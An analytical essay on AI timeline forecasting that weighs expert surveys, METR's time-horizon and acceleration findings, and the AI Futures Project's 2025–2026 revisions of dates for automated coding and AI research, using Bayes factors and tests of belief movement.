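The panel's next underestimate became apparent in less than three weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of the gain the median expert had expected over eight months.

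Even so, the panel's long-range dates are still far from those of scaling-based forecasters. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the expert's median date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The definition is demanding, since AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

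The AI Impacts survey covers a broader group of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Year of survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

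The median moved 19 years earlier over eight years of surveys, to 2042. Researchers who were asked about automating every occupation gave a median of 2098, 56 years later. The two questions aren't identical, but the gap is too large for either date to be a settled opinion. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of an opposite bias, since surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

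How well the researchers have done also depends on when somebody checks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written the year after ChatGPT appeared, reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall pace "just right". Progress in mathematics has since been very different from what researchers forecast. According to Todd, the 2024 survey's median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, though independent validation could take years.

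In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a second result, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic about mathematics than the AI Impacts researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the most doubtful quarter at most 30%. If the proofs hold up, they multiply the odds favoring the optimistic quarter's view over the doubtful quarter's by at least 2.7. A question about 2027 would have distinguished better between forecasters. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing it by the end of that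 year, and calls that estimate "woefully off".

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His evidence includes revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

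AI Forecast Ledger marks predictions by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as failures. Todd's verdict on company leaders seems to conflict with this, mostly because he measures delays rather than counting hits and misses. A prediction that comes true five months late is a miss in the Ledger but only a small error by Todd's measure. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and several concern areas where AI did unusually well, so his ranking of the groups is more trustworthy than the size of the errors he found.

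### The hypothesis and the forecaster

A bad record can suggest that a forecaster's hypothesis is less likely to be true, or that the forecaster deserves less weight in future. People often draw both conclusions when the evidence supports only the second.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* notes that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference were similarly confident, expecting ten men to make a significant advance in two months. The failure of Simon's prediction was strong evidence against the view that the programming methods of 1965 were nearly enough. It was hardly any evidence against scaling, because someone who thinks ability depends on computing power would have expected his prediction to fail, given that computers in 1985 had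 a tiny fraction of today's power.

The failure does give some evidence about how far to trust confident dates from AI researchers. Suppose a well-informed forecaster's claims come true 80% of the time, and an uninformed forecaster's come true 30% of the time, the same rate as such claims in general. A listener who thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either kind should give the forecaster's next claim a 55% chance of coming true. After two misses, the chance that the forecaster is well informed falls to under 8%, and the chance that the next claim comes true falls to 34%.

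Her bad record therefore takes the listener back to roughly 30%, where he would have been if she had said nothing, but gives him no reason to go lower. If he relied on published trends rather than her word, he can ignore her record, although the misses themselves may still count against the trends.

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made over about sixty years, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, another such prediction should barely change our estimate of the date. But the pattern doesn't make AI in twenty years less likely. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column.

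The opposite case, a good hypothesis with a bad date, is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the brain, and then how soon companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her main premises have held up remarkably well, but that her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. The 2050s haven't arrived, so anyone who already calls the date an error is relying on other forecasts. Cotra also came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so the date was a poor reason to ignore her.

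A forecaster who is always wrong in the same direction can still be useful, because readers can correct the bias and keep the information in the predictions. Todd's rule for company leaders, for example, is to read a prediction of six months as six to 18 months. This correction doesn't work for a forecaster whose errors are large and go in both directions.

Critics tend to blur these distinctions in their broadest claims. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes Casey Mock's view that the predictions of people worried about AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". The passage gives no count of predictions, and most of it concerns these people's failure to foresee how politicians would behave. If Mock is right about that failure, it is a reason to distrust their political forecasts, but it is weak evidence about whether they have misjudged how fast AI improves.

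### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best direct test of whether good short-range forecasters are also right about the long run. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored the 38 questions whose outcomes are known.

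On AI, the experts did clearly better. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

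Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. But the same few models produced most of the results in the table. If the correlation between results is 0.6, four of them count as about 1.4 independent ones, and the factor falls to about 4.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, because the experts' greater optimism about technology helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. For example, experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore owe something to general optimism, as well as to knowing more about AI.

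The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The most and least accurate quarters held similar views about 2100. The test was weak because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy. It also concerned risk, whereas this report is about dates. Still, if the true correlation between short-range and long-range skill were 0.2, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average on short-range questions to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on long-range ones.

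In the tournament, extending the current trend beat the typical individual forecaster, and combining everyone's forecasts didn't clearly improve on that. This is encouraging for scaling-based forecasters, but much of the success came from slow-moving variables, and all of it came within about three years.

Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the tournament, worked with several colleagues on *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. So short-range skill can be a sign of long-range skill, at least within one subject and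 for things that change slowly. Superintelligence is a harder case because nobody has seen it happen.

The evidence on the best forecasters covers much shorter periods than the two to twenty years that matter here. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away.

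Skill at one kind of forecasting question may also not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Forecasts of superintelligence often depend on conditions too, such as companies not slowing down.

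### Better benchmarks without a changed economy

Hanania accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but asks why there is so little sign of it in growth, jobs or daily life. A good record of predicting how quickly AI will improve may not support predictions that it will transform the world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also leaves open the possibility that even human-level AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

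Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, applies a similar argument to ability itself. He points out that METR's best-known graph covers only software tasks and counts 50% success as enough. He also thinks much of the recent gain came from tools around the models, such as programs that check their work. He doesn't think beating the trend on that graph is evidence of a step towards broad superintelligence. His objection to the 50% threshold is the weakest, because the 80% time horizon also doubled within weeks in spring 2026. His objection that the tasks are all software is stronger, and Naam adds that benchmark makers favour tidy tasks because a computer has to mark them.

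In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators. Revenue is one such indicator, and it beat the forecasts by more than any benchmark did. But revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the American economy, so it can grow extremely fast for some time before it shows up in GDP. Most forecasters had expected no large economic effect by now, so the lack of one barely helps us decide between short timelines and Hanania's view.

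Suppose AI is either improving slowly, improving quickly but mainly on tests, or improving quickly at nearly everything. Benchmark scores that beat forecasts don't distinguish well between these possibilities either. All the probabilities here are invented.

| | Slow | Fast on tests | Fast at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of beating the benchmark forecasts | 20% | 50% | 60% |
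| Posterior after beating them | 27% | 41% | 32% |

The benchmark results raise the probability of the third possibility, the one that leads to superintelligence, from 20% to 32%, so they are evidence for it, contrary to what Marcus suggests. But nearly all of the gain comes from slow progress becoming less likely. The results hardly help to choose between the two fast possibilities.

A result from ordinary work would do that much better. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of passing a demanding test of real work within a year if it is improving at nearly everything, and a 10% chance otherwise. Passing would raise the probability of the third possibility from 32% to about 74%, and failing would lower it to about 18%, slightly below where it began. Few forecasts of this kind are available to check. Todd mentions one in which most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end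 of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

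## A worked case from 2025 and 2026: the AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. It published medians and reasons each time, so outsiders can check how its forecasters handled new evidence. The record is easy to misread because the group has forecast dates for several different milestones.

An Automated Coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The "superhuman coder" in the group's 2025 forecasts was a similar but somewhat harder milestone. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would replace the human researchers too. The group uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), or "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", to mean AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

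| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
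| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier between August and November, although both dates were in 2027. The August date was for automated coding, while the November date was for automated research, which he had previously expected about a year after automated coding.

### Reading a Bayes factor from two medians

A median gives even odds on arrival by that date. If a later forecast gives that same date a probability of P, the implied Bayes factor is therefore

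$$\frac{P}{1-P}$$

In August, Lifland and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate this. Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Those waits of about 5, 15 and 44 months from the forecast roughly triple at each step, so a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fits them well. That curve puts the chance of arrival by mid-2028, his previous median, at about 68%. The implied factor is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.

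The other factors in the next table are rougher because they depend on assuming that each forecaster's curve kept the same proportional width from one forecast to the next, and that "likely" in November meant 60% for Kokotajlo and anything above 50% for Lifland.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | AGI | about 0.3 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | about 2.5 | about 1.3 |
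| August 2026 | Automated Coder | about 2 | about 1.1 |
| November 2026 | SAR before 2028 | about 4 | at least 4 |

In April both men moved their medians about 18 months earlier, but Kokotajlo's odds changed much more than Lifland's. Lifland's distribution is far wider (in August it reached 90% only in October 2070), so an 18-month shift covers little of his probability. The changes in odds also partly reflect changes to the model, which are not evidence about the world.

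### Later in 2025, earlier in April

The project's timelines lengthened in 2025, after a year in which AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario. The change came largely from a new forecasting model in which AI sped up research less before it automated coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons for reversing much of this change. They had switched to a new version of METR's time horizon tests and added results for three new AI models. They now thought the time horizon doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. And Kokotajlo had cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

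Reaching three working years (6,000 hours) from an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours takes 12 doublings. That is 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 48 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one working year removes another six months. The faster doubling time therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the change, at least before the model adds any acceleration.

Only the new models' results were new evidence. The group attributed the faster doubling time partly to further analysis of data it already had. The lower requirement was a judgement about how capable a coding agent seemed, and nobody has measured the time horizon at which a company could lay off its engineers.

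The forecasters also cited revenue from Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion a year in early February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than the forecasters did. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

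### A new method in August

By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons, because it was unclear how long a time horizon automated coding would take and people strongly disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate. Its preferred replacement was coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. If the gain above 1 grows exponentially, the wait is

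$$\text{months} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{\text{uplift needed} - 1}{\text{uplift today} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give November 2027, and one of seven months would give early 2029.

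The inputs were poorly known. METR's February study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures mean the uplift above 1 doubled about every two months, but the group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the last survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

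According to Lifland and colleagues, forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only weak support for those dates, because he chose the inputs for all three forecasts. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

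They described their timelines as slightly shorter, which was fair for Lifland. But Kokotajlo's expected wait for an Automated Coder had fallen from about 27 months to 15 in four and a half months. A small part of the change might have come from a difference in what they were forecasting, because they now all assumed development as fast as technically feasible, and some of them hadn't before.

### What METR found at Anthropic

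The November revision relied mainly on METR's report of 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's main finding is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including unreleased models raised the estimate. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier figure in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7.

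A ratio like this can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the normal earlier pace was really 13.5 points, the ratio is only 1.4. METR does get 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggests the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also says it might have overestimated the acceleration, in part because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report.

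METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and interviews with staff were consistent with AI doubling the pace. It also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Both views could be right, since a company can spend more on researchers and experiments as well as on training compute.

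Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used. The same calculation with the figure for all developers, 1.4, gives about 1.3. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's finding would hardly have been surprising if the figure for all developers were used.

Anthropic's redactions make it hard for the public to choose between these readings. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. But it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

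Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's judgement still deserves some weight, because its researchers hadn't expected a large acceleration and because they contradicted Anthropic's own account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

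### The 4% figure

Soon after the forecasters responded to METR's report, thezvi wrote that Kokotajlo had given this much acceleration a probability of about 4%. In the original post, Lifland and colleagues reported a figure of less than 4%. It came from the version of the group's model that used Kokotajlo's inputs, so it was not necessarily his own considered probability. The distinction is small in his case, because in August he had adopted the model's forecast for an Automated Coder almost unchanged.

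Someone who really believed the probability was 4% should not have accepted the acceleration because of METR's report alone. Moving from 4% to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 24, and the report is far from conclusive, since METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were only a factor of 1.3. If the report was four times as likely if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 than if it wasn't, someone who started at 4% should end at about 14%.

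The forecasters treated the acceleration as probably real, so they must have trusted METR a great deal, had other evidence, or doubted their own model. Doubting the model was sensible. A forecaster who saw a 30% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of acceleration this large if it was, would have put the overall probability of such acceleration at 18% beforehand. The same report would have raised that to 46%.

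In August, however, the group's doubts about its model mostly pushed dates later. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also mentioned some evidence for earlier dates, including early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. The model's mistakes could also make its dates too late, and a forecaster who widens a distribution only toward later dates will be badly surprised if progress is fast.

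### From METR's estimate to 2027

On 10 November all the forecasters in the group said that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave AI that can do all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They had used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
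| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The group also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if better software alone can keep speeding up AI research. Many critics dispute that condition.

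Most of the methods use data from one company, and several use the same acceleration estimate or staff surveys, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods. The first four don't include any further speed-up from automation, which would make their forecasts too late. Staff may also overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the second method's forecast too early.

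The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The group took its August model, kept its inputs and discarded every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. In August, fewer than 4% of the simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs had reached that level, so this date depends on unusual runs of a model that had just made a poor prediction. In those runs, AI typically matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later, because AI's effect was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs it had kept. The forecasters called their attempt to explain the model's error highly preliminary.

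### Naam's sixteen minutes

Naam thinks people who make forecasts like these mistake test results for useful work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from the companies' internal data that AI completes 80% of real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because Naam allowed for researchers setting unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that AI uses.

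Estimates from benchmark scores are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data of this kind when they started, but he thinks they should use it now.

Progress can be fast even when the gap is large. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each. If the gap stays the same size, AI will do at work in 20 months what benchmarks suggest it can do today. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more serious, because it would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. That claim depends mainly on OpenAI's figures from June to October, a short period in which the company also changed its method.

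Part of the gap may exist because METR times generally skilled programmers. It had estimated that specialists in the relevant code could be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. In April, Greenblatt had estimated a similar gap of two or three times for Redwood Research, and he didn't think that gap was growing quickly. Because tenfold is an upper limit, though, part of Naam's larger gap probably remains.

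Changes in how researchers use AI could also hide progress. As AI improves, they may give it harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, so its success rate on ten-minute tasks could stay level even as it became more useful. OpenAI could check this by giving new models a fixed sample of old requests.

METR and Naam could also both be right about the present, because AI has so far sped up research mainly by assisting people. A researcher who hands over forty ten-minute jobs a day can get much more done, even if the AI would fail at a day's work alone. So a 16-minute time horizon is compatible with a doubled pace. That horizon is harder to reconcile with SAR in 2027, because replacing every researcher requires AI to handle long and messy projects alone. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure how far the acceleration extends to others. It also noted that its index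 has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

Naam's argument counts most against the April revision, which relied on time horizons. By August the group gave more weight to coding uplift, which directly measures how much AI helps people but relies heavily on self-reports from staff. Naam's figures come from records of actual tasks, so they are a useful check on those reports.

### Too late or too far

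thezvi made two criticisms of the November revisions that seem to point in opposite directions. He thought most of the change should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He also worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

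The first criticism is partly right. A forecaster who thought in September that METR would probably confirm the companies' claims should have made most of the change to their forecast then. But companies preparing to sell shares have reasons to overstate their progress, and an outside review by people who expected a smaller effect is better evidence than the claim it confirms. The public risk report that METR called understated would also have misled anyone who relied on it.

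The disagreement about overreaction is smaller than it seems, since thezvi put SAR in 2027 at under 50% but not far under. Suppose SAR has a 65% chance of arriving in 2027 if METR's estimate is about right, and 15% if the true acceleration is much smaller. Someone who gives METR's estimate an 80% chance of being about right gets 55% for SAR in 2027 and would call it likely, while someone who gives it 60% gets 45% and wouldn't.

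### A test for excessive movement

Under conservation of expected evidence, the expected change in a rational forecaster's probability is zero, though the actual change can be large. The three revisions in the same direction in 2026 are only weak evidence that the group kept reacting too little, because if each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would match a quarter of the time. The rule also doesn't apply to medians, which can drift predictably even when a forecaster makes no mistake.

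The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test of how much beliefs should move in total. They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster whose probability goes from $p_0$ to $p_T$,

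$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

The result follows from the rule about expected changes. If the next probability averages $p_t$, the expected squared change is $E[p_{t+1}^2] - p_t^2$. The expected fall in uncertainty is the same, because the terms that aren't squared cancel. A forecaster whose beliefs move a lot should therefore, on average, become much more certain, so someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% is probably reacting to noise.

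Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and will receive two independent reports, each 80% likely to be right. The first moves the forecast to 80% or 20%. If the second agrees, the forecast goes to about 94% or 6%, and if it disagrees, the forecast returns to 50%.

| Second report | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 68% | 0.11 | 0.195 |
| Disagrees | 32% | 0.18 | 0 |
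| Average | | 0.132 | 0.132 |

When the reports disagree, the forecaster appears to have changed their mind twice for nothing. This happens to a perfect Bayesian 32% of the time. The two measures only have to match on average, so one sequence can't show that a forecaster overreacts.

The next table applies the test to Kokotajlo. Its probabilities are rough estimates chosen to fit his published medians, and the first and last rows involve the most guesswork.

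| Forecast made | Automated Coder before 2029 | SAR before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 65% | 45% |
| January 2026 | 37% | 16% |
| April 2026 | 59% | 25% |
| August 2026 | 78% | 26% |
| November 2026 | 90% | 60% |
| Total movement | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Fall in uncertainty | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The two totals are fairly close for the Automated Coder, and would be almost equal if the starting forecast were 60% instead of 65%. Kokotajlo's forecast for SAR before 2028 moved a lot, but he ended about as uncertain as he began. If he revised any of his forecasts too much, it was this near-term one.

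Even that result isn't very unusual. For a rational forecaster, the expected sum of the movement so far and the remaining uncertainty always equals the initial uncertainty, which was about 0.25. For SAR the sum has reached 0.45. A quantity that can't be negative and averages 0.25 is 0.45 or more at most 55% of the time. The true chance could be much lower, but to calculate it we would need to know what kinds of evidence Kokotajlo expected to see. A convincing test would need many forecasts on unrelated questions, but nearly all of this group's questions depend on the same few trends.

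### Whether the lengthening in 2025 was a mistake

In 2025, the group could not have seen most of the acceleration that surprised it in November 2026. METR compares progress before and after October 2025, attributes much of the early acceleration to causes other than AI, and thinks AI's share grew later. The evidence available in 2025 pointed against acceleration. Progress was slower than in the scenario, the largest training runs had not produced a jump, and METR's trial had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI.

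The 5.5-month doubling time in the January 2026 forecast was also defensible, because it lay between the 2025 pace of about 4.4 months and the long-run average of about seven, and nobody knew which would last. Using 4.4 months for 12 doublings would have brought the forecast date forward by about 13 months.

The group had less reason to be so confident that AI would do little to speed up research before coding was automated. That assumption accounted for much of the shift to later dates, and nobody had good data on it. If the group had moved its median later but put more probability on a rapid acceleration, its forecast would have fitted the evidence of 2025 and it would have been less surprised a year afterwards.

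Lifland's record shows the risk of judging old forecasts by newer ones. In April 2025 his group's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he moved his own median to 2030 because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he was glad he had, because 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later his median for SAR, a harder milestone, was 2027. If that is right, even the model's date for the superhuman coder was too late.

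Outcomes will be a better guide, and the first important one is due at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's probability that SAR would arrive before 2028 was an estimated 45% in April 2025 and 16% in January 2026. The Brier score squares the difference between a forecast probability and the result, so lower is better. If SAR arrives before 2028, the April estimate would score 0.30 and the January estimate 0.71. If it doesn't, they would score 0.20 and 0.03.
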